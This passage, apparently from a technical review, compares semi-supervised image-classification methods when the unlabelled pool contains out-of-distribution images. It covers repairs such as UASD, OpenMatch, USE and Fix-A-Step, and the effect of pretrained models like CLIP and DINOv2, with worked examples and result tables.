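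### Which methods have direct evidence?

The table lists measurements of models trained on contaminated pools. A dash means that there is no known measurement:

| Method | ECE on known classes | Confidence on OOD examples | AUROC for OOD examples | Dropout or ensemble uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | – | – | – | – |
| Mean Teacher | – | – | – | – |
| VAT | – | – | – | – |
| FixMatch | *CaliMatch*; Mishra and colleagues | *C-Score*; *CaliMatch* | Saito and colleagues; Fan and colleagues | – |
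| FlexMatch | Mishra and colleagues | *C-Score* | Fan and colleagues | – |

The table has no figures for pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher or VAT. Even for FixMatch, only *CaliMatch* compares expected calibration error (ECE) at different contamination ratios. Mishra and colleagues' figures come from STL-10, whose unlabelled pool contains an unknown share of OOD images. The *C-Score* figures give only the share of OOD images that passed the threshold.

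The gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Huang and colleagues have already trained all three methods at several contamination levels, and Chen and colleagues did the same with pseudo-labelling and VAT for *USE*, but both studies report accuracy. Calculating ECE requires only the predictions on the same test images, and AUROC also requires predictions on some OOD images. Dropout and ensembles would take more work, and they might reveal uncertainty that a single prediction doesn't show, but not mistakes that every network learned from the same pool.

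## Do filtering, reweighting and other repairs work?

Most repairs improve on the method they start from, at least in their designers' own tests. They do less well against the labelled-only baseline. When He and colleagues tested five repairs in one set-up and added every available unseen-class image, all five scored below that baseline on CIFAR-100 and two did on CIFAR-10. Some of these repairs remove suspicious examples from the unlabelled pool or give them less weight. Others keep every example and change what the network learns from it.

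### UASD: average every past prediction

Uncertainty-Aware Self-Distillation (UASD) is the method in which Chen and colleagues average all of the network's past predictions for an image equally:

qₜ(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₜ(x)) / t

The average serves as a soft training target, and its highest probability serves as the image's confidence. A filter compares that confidence with a threshold τₜ, which is the mean confidence on held-out labelled images. Chen and colleagues recompute the threshold after every epoch, so nobody has to choose it by hand. The loss for an unlabelled image is

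unlabelled loss = w(t) × [1 if max qₜ(x) ≥ τₜ, otherwise 0] × cross-entropy(qₜ(x), current prediction)

where the weight w(t) rises gradually during training.

In the earlier example, the network gave the ship an average probability of 0.675 of being a horse, although its latest prediction was 0.95. If the network's mean confidence on the held-out animals is 0.80, UASD leaves the ship out, whereas FixMatch would accept it. But UASD would also leave out a real horse that the network was slow to recognise.

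Chen and colleagues compared UASD with older methods, using 100 labels per class. In the first two tests, half of the pool's classes were unseen. In the last, the labelled images came from CIFAR-100 and the pool from Tiny ImageNet, and 86.5% of the pool's classes were unseen. SWA is Athiwaratkun and colleagues' longer weight averaging. These are the test errors, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet pool |
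|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 39.8 | 61.6 | 48.3 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| VAT | 43.8 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| Mean Teacher | 41.0 | 60.5 | 49.7 |
| SWA | 37.7 | 58.0 | 44.6 |
| UASD | 35.9 | 57.2 | 42.8 |

UASD did best throughout, but SWA, which has no filter, achieved between 55% and 82% of UASD's gain over the baseline. Some of SWA's gain might not need unlabelled data, since the comparison doesn't include a network with averaged weights trained only on labelled data. The filter also seems to matter less to UASD than the soft targets do. On CIFAR-10, removing the filter did less harm than replacing the soft targets with hard labels.

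Chen and colleagues also plotted the average confidence of the training targets on the unlabelled images. For Mean Teacher, it was the same whether none or all of the images came from unseen classes, while for SWA and UASD it varied with the share of unseen classes. The Mean Teacher result is a rare direct measurement of its confidence on a contaminated pool, and it supports their claim that a consistency loss can leave a network overconfident about images from unseen classes.

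### DS3L: learn a weight for each example

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, replace the filter with a learned weight. In their method, DS3L, a small second network with parameters α computes a weight w(x; α) for each unlabelled example. Training solves two nested problems:

inner problem: find the classifier θ(α) that minimises labelled loss + Σ w(x; α) × unlabelled loss(x)

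outer problem: find the α for which θ(α) has the lowest labelled loss

A single training step shows how this works. Let g_L be the gradient of the labelled loss and g_x the gradient of the unlabelled loss on example x. A step of size η changes the labelled loss by about

−η × (g_L·g_L + Σ w(x) g_L·g_x)

If g_L·g_x is positive, a larger weight on x lowers the labelled loss further. If it is negative, a larger weight works against lowering that loss, so solving the outer problem reduces the weight.

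In practice, solving the inner problem exactly takes too much computation. *How Out-of-Distribution Data Hurts Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) notes that DS3L relies on low-order approximations because of vanishing gradients and limited memory.

Guo and colleagues state that, in theory, DS3L never does worse than learning from the labels alone. This is plausible for the labelled loss, because setting the weight of every unlabelled example to zero gives the labelled-only baseline, but the guarantee is weaker for accuracy on new images. If the network and the weights are both optimised exactly on the same labelled images, no choice of weights can give a lower labelled loss than zero weights. Any gain then has to come from using a separate clean set or from optimising only approximately.

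The experiments don't settle whether DS3L is safe in practice. Guo and colleagues report that it still gained from a pool with more than 60% unseen-class data, while existing methods were worse than supervised learning at 40%. Huang and colleagues tested it on the six-animal task with 400 labels per class and half the pool's classes unseen. Its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary pseudo-labelling and 81.6% for FixMatch, and it took three times as long to train as a standard method. Saito and colleagues left DS3L and UASD out of their comparison because the published errors of both methods on CIFAR-10 were higher than the 20.0% error of their own network trained only on labelled data.

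### OpenMatch: one detector per class

Saito and colleagues' OpenMatch trains its accept-or-reject detectors, one per known class, alongside the usual softmax classifier.

On a labelled image, the loss involves only two of the detectors:

detector loss = −log(probability that the true class accepts) − log(probability that the most accepting wrong class rejects)

Suppose that for a labelled cat, the cat detector's acceptance probability is 0.9, the dog detector's is 0.3 and the horse detector's is 0.1. The loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7, or 0.46. The second term corrects the dog detector because it is closer than the horse detector to wrongly accepting the cat. Training with this loss moves each detector's boundary close to its own class.

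OpenMatch adds two losses on unlabelled images. An entropy penalty with a weight of 0.1 pushes each detector towards a confident prediction, and a consistency loss penalises differences between the detectors' outputs on two crops of the same image. The consistency loss doesn't convert outputs into hard labels because, Saito and colleagues argue, an OOD image has no labelled neighbours to give it a reliable one.

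After ten epochs, OpenMatch starts to select images for FixMatch. It selects an image if the detector for the classifier's top class gives the image a probability of at least 0.5 of belonging to that class. If the classifier labels a ship as a horse and the horse detector gives it a probability of 0.3, OpenMatch leaves the ship out. At test time, the same rule labels the ship an outlier.

With 50 labels per class on the six-animal task, OpenMatch had an error of 10.4%, about half the previous best of 20.3%. Other groups have had less success with it. Huang and colleagues report its accuracy with 400 labels per class and half the classes unseen as 82.3% in one place and 79.6% in another. FixMatch scored 81.6%, so OpenMatch may not have beaten it.

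### USE: clean the pool before training

Uncertainty Structure Estimation (USE) runs once, before semi-supervised training begins. Chen and colleagues train a proxy model on the labelled data and compute the entropy of its prediction for every unlabelled example. They then compare the distribution of these entropies with a flat one. With k classes, entropy runs from 0 to log k, so the flat distribution has a density of 1/log k everywhere. The threshold u* is the first entropy at which the observed density p̂ falls to that level:

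u* = smallest u such that p̂(u) = 1/log k and p̂ is not rising at u

USE discards every example whose entropy is above u*. With three classes, the flat density is 0.91. If the observed density starts above 0.91 and drops to it at an entropy of 0.45, then u* is 0.45. USE would keep a photograph with class probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which has an entropy of 0.11, and discard one with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which has an entropy of 0.83.

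The flat reference represents a pool with no structure, in which the model is as likely to be sure as unsure. This choice is a convention, and Chen and colleagues note that other references would also work. The proxy's mistakes also carry over to the method, because any OOD example that the proxy classifies with low entropy stays in the pool, and this will include many near-OOD examples.

These are the CIFAR-100 accuracies with 200 labels, in per cent. The labelled-only baseline was 64.7%:

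| Method and contaminant | Clean pool | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 0.8 | Average over six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling, Tiny ImageNet | 67.6 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| with USE | 67.4 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Pseudo-labelling, house numbers | 68.1 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| with USE | 67.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| VAT, Tiny ImageNet | 69.8 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| with USE | 73.2 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
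| VAT, house numbers | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| with USE | 72.9 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.9 |

USE helped VAT most, by 14.5 points when Tiny ImageNet made up 80% of the pool. VAT also gained about three points on the clean pool, where USE had no OOD images to remove. VAT's penalty is usually largest where predictions are uncertain, so it may benefit from the removal of uncertain images whether or not they are OOD. Pseudo-labelling gained one point on average with Tiny ImageNet and almost nothing with house numbers. Its two clean-pool results without USE differ by half a point even though neither pool contained OOD images, so differences of that size mean little.

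USE sometimes lowered the accuracy of methods with a confidence threshold. With house numbers, it reduced FixMatch's average from 67.8% to 66.9% and UDA's from 71.6% to 70.3%, although Chen and colleagues state that average accuracy rose for every method. With 1,000 labels, it did raise every average, including pseudo-labelling's by about half a point and VAT's by one to three points. On Yelp reviews, it made no real difference to pseudo-labelling.

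### Fix-A-Step: the case against filtering

Huang and colleagues argue that removing OOD images is the wrong aim. They used the true labels to filter every vehicle (the OOD images) out of the unlabelled pool, and found the accuracy of several methods underwhelming. Their own method, Fix-A-Step, keeps the vehicles and did better at every level of contamination.

This evidence against filtering is weaker than it looks. In the six-animal task, vehicles replace animals in the pool, so a perfect filter at the 75% level leaves only horses. Huang and colleagues list class imbalance as a possible cause, along with untuned settings and batch normalisation. The *SSB* result supports them more directly, because removing falsely labelled vehicles also lowered accuracy there.

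Fix-A-Step changes two things in each training step. It first blends every labelled image with another image from the batch, which may be unlabelled. Suppose the other image is the car, with predicted probabilities of 0.25 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.45 for horse. Fix-A-Step sharpens these by squaring and rescaling them, which gives 0.18, 0.25 and 0.57. A blend of 80% labelled cat and 20% car then has a target of about 0.84 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.11 for horse. The car mostly adds variety to the image, and its doubtful label has little effect on the target.

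Fix-A-Step's other change is to compare the labelled gradient g_L with the unlabelled gradient g_U for each batch. It uses both only if their dot product g_L·g_U is positive. Otherwise it takes the step with g_L alone.

In an example where g_L = (2, 1) and the unlabelled loss has a weight of 1, the update depends on g_U. If g_U = (1, −1), the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the gradients are compatible and the update moves the network's parameters in the direction opposite to their sum, (3, 0). If g_U = (−2, 1), the dot product is −4 + 1 = −3, so the update leaves out g_U and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to (2, 1).

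With a step size of 0.1, that second step lowers the labelled loss by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Adding g_U would have lowered it by only about 0.2. The rule can therefore discard an unlabelled gradient that would slow the fall in the labelled loss without reversing it. Huang and colleagues prove that the chosen direction always reduces the labelled loss on the current batch if the step is small enough. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee better accuracy, and that dropping a gradient may miss a chance to improve.

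They tested each part alone on the hardest version of the task, with 400 labels per class and no animals in the pool. The figures are test accuracy, in per cent:

| Training | Pseudo-labelling | Mean Teacher | VAT | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.45 | 73.75 | 73.87 | 78.45 |
| Gradient test only | 75.92 | 74.33 | 75.35 | 79.73 |
| Blending only | 77.88 | 78.38 | 77.87 | 81.53 |
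| Both | 78.72 | 79.23 | 78.52 | 82.73 |

Mean Teacher gained 5.5 points from the full Fix-A-Step method and 4.6 from blending alone. But Fix-A-Step also blends labelled images with each other, which can help when the labelled set is small, even without any vehicle images. The table has no row for blending only labelled images, so it doesn't show how much the vehicle images contributed.

Huang and colleagues also built a test called Heart2Heart from real medical data. The task is to recognise which of four standard views an ultrasound image of the heart shows. The labelled images came from 56 patient scans in Boston, and the unlabelled pool held 353,500 unsorted images from 5,486 scans. Routine scans include at least nine common views, so the pool contained views other than those four. The patients also differed, since about half of the labelled patients had a severe narrowing of the aortic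 valve, compared with fewer than 10% of people in general.

Fix-A-Step improved the Pi-model, VAT and FixMatch on new Boston scans, and all three then clearly beat the labelled-only baseline. It also did better than OpenMatch. The gains carried over to 7,231 images from 17 British hospitals and 2,000 from a French one, although every method was less accurate on the French images. These results are better evidence for practical use than another test on rearranged CIFAR-10 data, because the contamination wasn't artificial. The experiments didn't include Mean Teacher or pseudo-labelling.

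### Five repairs in one comparison

He and colleagues included five repaired methods in the experiments that keep the seen-class images fixed. Besides UASD, OpenMatch and Fix-A-Step, they ran MTCF, which alternates between training the classifier and updating an anomaly score for each image, and CAFA, which builds on the Pi-model. Fix-A-Step and OpenMatch both build on FixMatch here. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a clean pool and with all the unseen-class images added:

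| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, all unseen | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, all unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.8 | 41.5 | 41.1 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 22.2 |
| CAFA | 65.2 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 29.2 |
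| Fix-A-Step | 66.2 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 24.1 |

UASD was the most stable method on CIFAR-10, and He and colleagues count it as robust. But like ICT, it gained nothing from the useful images in the pool.

Fix-A-Step and OpenMatch reduced the damage to FixMatch. With all the unseen-class images added, Fix-A-Step beat FixMatch by 14.4 points on CIFAR-10 and OpenMatch beat it by 10.8, though both were still well below the baseline. MTCF had the best CIFAR-10 result of any method in the study but one of the worst on CIFAR-100, where it was 17 points below the baseline even with a clean pool. Ordinary pseudo-labelling ended ahead of four of the five repair methods on CIFAR-10 and all five on CIFAR-100.

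The type of contaminant also matters. When He and colleagues added 5,000 handwritten digits to the CIFAR-10 pool, Fix-A-Step's accuracy rose from 66.2% to between 68% and 69%. Plain FixMatch also improved when the same digits were added, so the repair may not have caused the gain.

Fix-A-Step's results here are hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues used a Wide ResNet and 50 or 400 labels per class, while He and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a different code library and 20 labels per class on both datasets. FixMatch was already working poorly in He and colleagues' set-up, and a repair can't be expected to fix that. Scarce labels could hurt Fix-A-Step in particular, because its gradient test relies on g_L to indicate the right direction, and g_L is a poor guide when it comes from a handful of images that the network may already have memorised. Scarce labels may also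 hurt UASD, which had 100 labels per class when it gained four to five points.

### Gradient rectification

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, keep the part of the unlabelled gradient that doesn't oppose the labelled one. If g_L·g_U is negative, they replace g_U with

g_U − (g_L·g_U / g_L·g_L) × g_L

In the conflicting example above, g_L·g_U is −3 and g_L·g_L is 5, so the new gradient is (−2, 1) + 0.6 × (2, 1) = (−0.8, 1.6), which is at right angles to g_L. The step still lowers the labelled loss by about 0.5, as Fix-A-Step's does, but the network also learns something from the unlabelled batch.

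Their measurements cast doubt on the usual account of the harm. They compared the gradients of unlabelled examples with the gradient that the true labels would give. Gradients from OOD examples were mostly nearly perpendicular to it, so they acted more like random noise than like a push in the opposite direction. The strongest conflicts came from difficult ID examples with wrong pseudo-labels. If this holds generally, a gradient test gives little information about OOD examples such as ships and cars, because when the dot product is near zero, its sign may be due to chance. That would fit the small gains from Fix-A-Step's gradient test alone.

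They added the projection to three existing methods. IOMatch treats all outliers as one extra class, and DAC looks for disagreement between several output layers. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10's six known classes, in per cent, by the number of labels per class:

| Method | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 26.7 | 29.3 | 38.3 |
| FixMatch | 83.7 | 90.7 | 93.5 |
| OpenMatch | 47.3 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
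| OpenMatch with projection | 47.4 | 52.8 | 65.2 |
| IOMatch | 89.9 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
| IOMatch with projection | 91.9 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| DAC | 86.7 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| DAC with projection | 87.6 | 92.6 | 93.3 |

The projection raised accuracy in every column, by 2.0 points at most, and most gains on CIFAR-100 were under a point. With three runs and standard deviations of more than a point in many cells, few individual gains are certain, but their direction is consistent. Training took about 11% longer.

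Which layers were corrected mattered as much as the projection itself. With five labels, the DAC result rose to 90.4% instead of 87.6% when the projection covered only the output layers. Correcting the earlier layers worked better for IOMatch, and a developer can't know in advance which choice will suit her method.

With 25 labels per class, unrepaired FixMatch matched the best repairs in the table and beat OpenMatch, which contains FixMatch, by 29 points. OpenMatch's detectors probably reject too many animals when labels are this scarce, a problem Chen and colleagues call "feature starvation". They didn't test pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher or VAT.

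### Hierarchical pseudo-labels

*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) arranges the known classes in a tree, so that a network can learn from an image of an unseen class by giving it the label of a broader category. If the known classes are cat, dog and horse, for example, a fox can be labelled as a carnivore. The method, SemiHOC, gives an image the pseudo-label of a category if the probabilities of that category and everything below it add up to more than 0.95.

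Suppose cats and dogs are grouped under "carnivore", and the network gives a fox a probability of 0.45 for dog, 0.12 for cat, 0.40 for some other carnivore, 0.02 for horse and 0.01 for some other animal. No single probability is near the 0.95 threshold, but the three carnivore probabilities add up to 0.97, so the fox gets the label "carnivore" rather than "dog" or "cat". FixMatch would not train on the fox at this point, but might later label it a dog.

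SemiHOC has a similar weakness, because the network gives OOD images increasingly specific labels as training goes on. Wallin and colleagues noticed that the network assigns most of a category's correct labels early and the wrong ones later, in a separate wave. In each epoch, SemiHOC therefore counts how many images receive each label for the first time. Once the count for a category falls below 1% of its first peak, SemiHOC adds no new images to that category. With suitable settings, this rule accepted about 80% of all labels and only about 10% of the wrong ones.

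The score is the average distance in the tree between the predicted and the true category, so lower is better. These are results for iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, averaged over known and unseen classes:

| Method | 10 labels per class | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| FixMatch-style pseudo-labels at each level | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SemiHOC | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
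| All labels for the known classes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Training with hierarchical pseudo-labels worked better than ignoring the unlabelled pool, while training with ordinary pseudo-labels worked worse. With 20 labels per class, SemiHOC slightly beat a model that had every label for the known classes but no unlabelled data. On a set of ImageNet classes, SemiHOC's advantage over simpler hierarchical pseudo-labels nearly disappeared. All these models used features from a large pretrained network.

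Wallin and colleagues also trained a version with correct branch labels for the whole pool. On the known classes alone, its distance was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the model with every known-class label. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that images from unseen classes can help if their labels are right. But the approach needs a tree that reflects what the images look like, and such a tree has no useful place for a ship in the animal pool. The test images also came from the same unseen classes as the pool.

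Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, argue that methods such as OpenMatch and CaliMatch perform poorly when the unlabelled pool is unbalanced as well as contaminated, because they assume classes of equal size. Their method spaces the known classes evenly around a central point in the network's feature space and draws uncertain images towards that point. It improved on earlier methods by up to 3.25%.

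### What a clean validation set adds, and what it costs

Nearly all of these repairs rely on labelled images that are not used directly to train the classifier. UASD uses them to set its threshold, CaliMatch uses them to correct confidence, and Saito and colleagues used them to choose OpenMatch's settings. Developers can also use them to decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues measured each method's error on CIFAR-10 both at the epoch with the lowest validation error and as the median over the last 20 epochs. Most methods had higher error on the second measure because contamination kept degrading them late in training, while UASD scored about the same on both.

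Published results often rely on far more labelled validation images than a developer would have. UASD's validation set was 10% of the training data. If that means 10% of CIFAR-10's full training set, it held 5,000 images, more than twice the 2,400 labels the network trained on.

The number of labelled images the developer needs to hold back depends on how she will use them. Suppose she holds back 30 of her 300 labelled animal images. If confidence varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, she can estimate its mean to within about 0.07, which is precise enough to set a threshold like UASD's. But she can't use 30 images to tell whether a repair beats the labelled-only baseline, because even 100 are too few to measure accuracy reliably.

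A validation set of known classes also contains no ships, so a developer who picks settings by accuracy on it won't penalise a model for calling every ship a horse. For SemiHOC, Wallin and colleagues advise raising the learning rate and dropout as far as possible without significantly hurting performance on the known classes, which a developer can check without OOD labels. Raising them makes the network less confident, which helps with unseen classes but eventually hurts the known ones.

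## Does starting from a large pretrained model reduce the problem?

A pretrained model helps mainly by reducing the need for unlabelled data. Oliver and colleagues trained their usual network on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, then fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and no unlabelled ones. Its test error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for VAT with the entropy term, their best semi-supervised method, and 20.26% for the labelled-only baseline. OOD images in the unlabelled pool can't harm such a model, because it never trains on the pool.

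ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have many classes in common. When Oliver and colleagues removed the 252 ImageNet classes most like CIFAR-10's, the error rose to 12.91%. That is about the same as VAT's error, which varied by about 0.4 points between runs, and it keeps nine-tenths of the gain over the baseline. Fine-tuning the ImageNet network on house numbers gave no convincing results, so the pretraining images need to be related to the target images. Pretraining on ImageNet also uses more than a million labels, which cost money to collect.

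### Fine-tuning on labels alone

Newer vision models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures to their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, were trained on far more images. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether semi-supervised methods still improve these models. CIFAR-10 was too easy, since a linear classifier on DINOv2's unchanged features already gets 91.7% right. They chose six harder datasets, covering textures, scenes, satellite images, retinal scans, counting objects in synthetic pictures, and judging distance in road scenes. They used two label counts for each dataset, between 1 and 80 per class, making 12 tasks.

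Fine-tuning all the weights on the labels alone matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy training on the pool damages the general features the model started with. They therefore also tried two techniques that train only a small part of the model: LoRA, which learns small corrections to the weights, and AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable modules. One of the methods they compared, FineSSL, comes from *Erasing the Bias* (2024), which developed it for pretrained models. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 tasks, in per cent. The last two columns are for methods that label the whole pool once:

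| Model | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | FineSSL | Own pseudo-labels | Four models' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.9 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 52.5 | 61.5 |

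FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and FineSSL had lower averages than training on labels alone in 13 of 16 comparisons, but results varied widely between tasks. On satellite images with two labels per class, all four methods beat labels alone in every set-up, by up to 24 points. On the distance task with ten labels per class, DINOv2 with LoRA reached 71.7% on labels alone and at most 42.9% with any of the four methods.

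A better starting classifier didn't solve this. In a separate test with DINOv2, Zhang and colleagues started SoftMatch from a model they had already fine-tuned on the labels. Its accuracy on textures fell from 68.4% to 63.5% after SoftMatch trained on the pool. Poor settings may explain some of the losses, because the researchers chose settings without labelled validation images. They ranked the candidates by seven measures computed on unlabelled images. On average, this gave an accuracy 2.6 points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points below for random choice.

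### When pseudo-labels still help

Pseudo-labels helped more reliably when they came from several models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 on the labelled data, once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer, and had all four resulting models label the unlabelled data. If three models call a photograph a cat and one a dog, the target is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on these targets, with no confidence threshold. Counting votes worked better than averaging probabilities, probably because the most confident models would have dominated an average.

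The votes raised average accuracy by about 5 to 10 points over labels alone, while a single model's own pseudo-labels changed it by between −3.1 and +1.1 points. Some of the gain may come from combining the models' knowledge rather than from the unlabelled images. The main comparison does not include the accuracy of the four models voting directly on the test images, which would separate the two effects.

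These pools weren't deliberately contaminated, and the study didn't include Mean Teacher or VAT. If a pool contained ships, each of the four models would have to vote for an animal. A split vote on a ship would give a less confident target, but a unanimous vote for "horse" would label it a horse with full certainty.

### Leaving a contaminated pool unused

Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, compared semi-supervised methods on contaminated pools with CLIP models that ignored the pool. CLIP can classify without any training on the task, by checking whether a picture fits "a photo of a cat" better than "a photo of a dog". PromptSRC, one of the methods they tested, uses the labelled images to adjust the prompts. These are accuracies on the known classes, in per cent:

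| Task | FixMatch | Best semi-supervised method | CLIP without training | CLIP with PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the pool | 78.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-30 | 70.1 | 82.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 87.7 | 91.7 |

CLIP wasn't exposed to the contaminated pool here, so the table doesn't show that it would withstand contamination. The first row is also an uneven comparison, because CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, so the pool could offer little help. Still, a developer only needs the better classifier, and on these tasks she could have got it without the pool.

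Methods that use unlabelled data can still beat large pretrained models when the unlabelled pool is clean and the images are small. Given 250 CIFAR-10 labels, FixMatch reached 94.9% and PromptSRC 90.1%. On STL-10, whose images are three times as wide, CLIP scored 97.4% without further training, while Mean Teacher reached 78.6% and pseudo-labelling 72.0% with 1,000 labels. When Lv and colleagues shrank the STL-10 test images to 16 by 16 pixels, CLIP's accuracy fell to 49.3%.

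### Are OOD images easier to exclude?

Better features help detect OOD images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that CLIP and DINOv2 beat models pretrained on ImageNet by a large margin. On one test with closely related classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, 17% of the OOD images also passed with DINOv2's features and 30% with CLIP's, so a filter built on such features would still admit many near-OOD images.

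Like any softmax classifier, CLIP can also be confident about a picture that belongs to none of its classes. It compares the picture with each class name, divides the similarities by 0.01 and applies softmax. If a ship has similarities of 0.22 to "horse", 0.20 to "dog" and 0.19 to "cat", the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding "ship" to the class names could fix this, but only if the developer knows that the pool contains ships.

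*OpenCoS* (2021) includes a small test of training pretrained models on a contaminated pool, which detection tests don't cover. The models were pretrained with SimCLR, which learns features without labels, and the pool held 10,000 images from CIFAR-100's classes and 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet. With 25 labels per class, pretraining raised FixMatch's accuracy from 44.8% to 47.1% on a ResNet-50 but lowered it from 44.3% to 36.8% on a smaller Wide ResNet. *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (2021) started from models pretrained on ImageNet or on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, and found that unlabelled images from other classes often hurt accuracy.

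### Training CLIP on a contaminated pool

Liang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Unsupervised CLIP Fine-tuning with Universal Entropy Optimization*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained CLIP on unlabelled images and a list of class names, with no labelled images at all. One pool held only the listed classes, and another also held unlisted ones. The test images were the same in both cases. Their own method, UEO, minimises

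loss = Σ w(x) H(p(x)) − H(p̄)

where H is entropy and w(x) is larger for images on which CLIP is confident. The average prediction p̄ gives more weight to the doubtful images. The first term makes confident predictions more confident, and the second spreads the doubtful ones over the classes.

InfoMax, an older method, uses equal weights. UPL trains on pseudo-labels, and DANCE adapts a model to a new source of images. These results are in per cent, averaged over four image collections, with confidence as the OOD score:

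| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, contaminated | AUROC, clean | AUROC, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 64.9 | 64.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Entropy minimisation | 65.1 | 65.0 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| UPL (pseudo-labels) | 67.9 | 68.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| InfoMax | 69.5 | 69.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 |
| DANCE | 66.2 | 61.8 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| UEO | 69.1 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 74.4 |

Contamination hardly affected accuracy on the known classes for any method except DANCE, and it hardly changed UPL's AUROC. The effect was much milder than in most of the tests that trained FixMatch from scratch. A likely reason is that Liang and colleagues changed only the prompt and the scale and shift values in the normalisation layers, which limits the model's ability to learn errors such as classifying cars as horses.

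Accuracy did not reflect all the damage to the ranking. When InfoMax trained only the prompt on VisDA-C, one of the four collections, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but its AUROC fell from 81.2% to 73.8%.

In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found more harm with a stricter measure. They withheld the names of 20% or 30% of the classes during training but left their images in the pool. At test time they restored all the names and measured accuracy over every class. CLIP without further training averaged 54.8% on eight datasets. With 30% of the names missing, seven of nine existing methods fell below that, including UEO at 49.6%.

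Two of the nine methods show that repeated labelling can lower the score. FPL, which pseudo-labels the pool once, scored 54.8%, while GRIP, which relabels it every round and trains on more images each time, scored 49.9%. The problem remained with a stronger pretrained model, where GRIP averaged 68.2% on five datasets, against 71.1% without further training. Qin and colleagues' own method also groups the pool into twice as many clusters as there are known names and trains the model to tell the clusters apart. It scored 57.7% on the original eight datasets.

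The two studies are compatible because Qin and colleagues count mistakes on the withheld classes. A developer who only wants to sort cats, dogs and horses may not care whether her model can still recognise ships, though she would if she later added them to the task.

### Unseen classes that the model has already seen

CLIP's captioned training pictures almost certainly included cars and ships. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, calls this overlap "OOD information leakage" and considers it inevitable when tests use everyday objects. Ships are still an unseen class in the animal pool, but the overlap changes what a comparison with a network trained from scratch can show.

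CLIP has also learned from captioned pictures of the target classes, so "100 labels per class" understates its supervision. If it separates ships from animals because its pretraining included ships, its success is little evidence of how it would handle kinds of image missing from that pretraining. The advantage is still real for a pool of ordinary web photographs, but it may not carry over to microscope slides or satellite images, and the survey recommends testing on such specialised data. Oliver and colleagues' experiment without the 252 classes tested the effect of overlap between the pretraining data and the target classes, not overlap with the contaminants.

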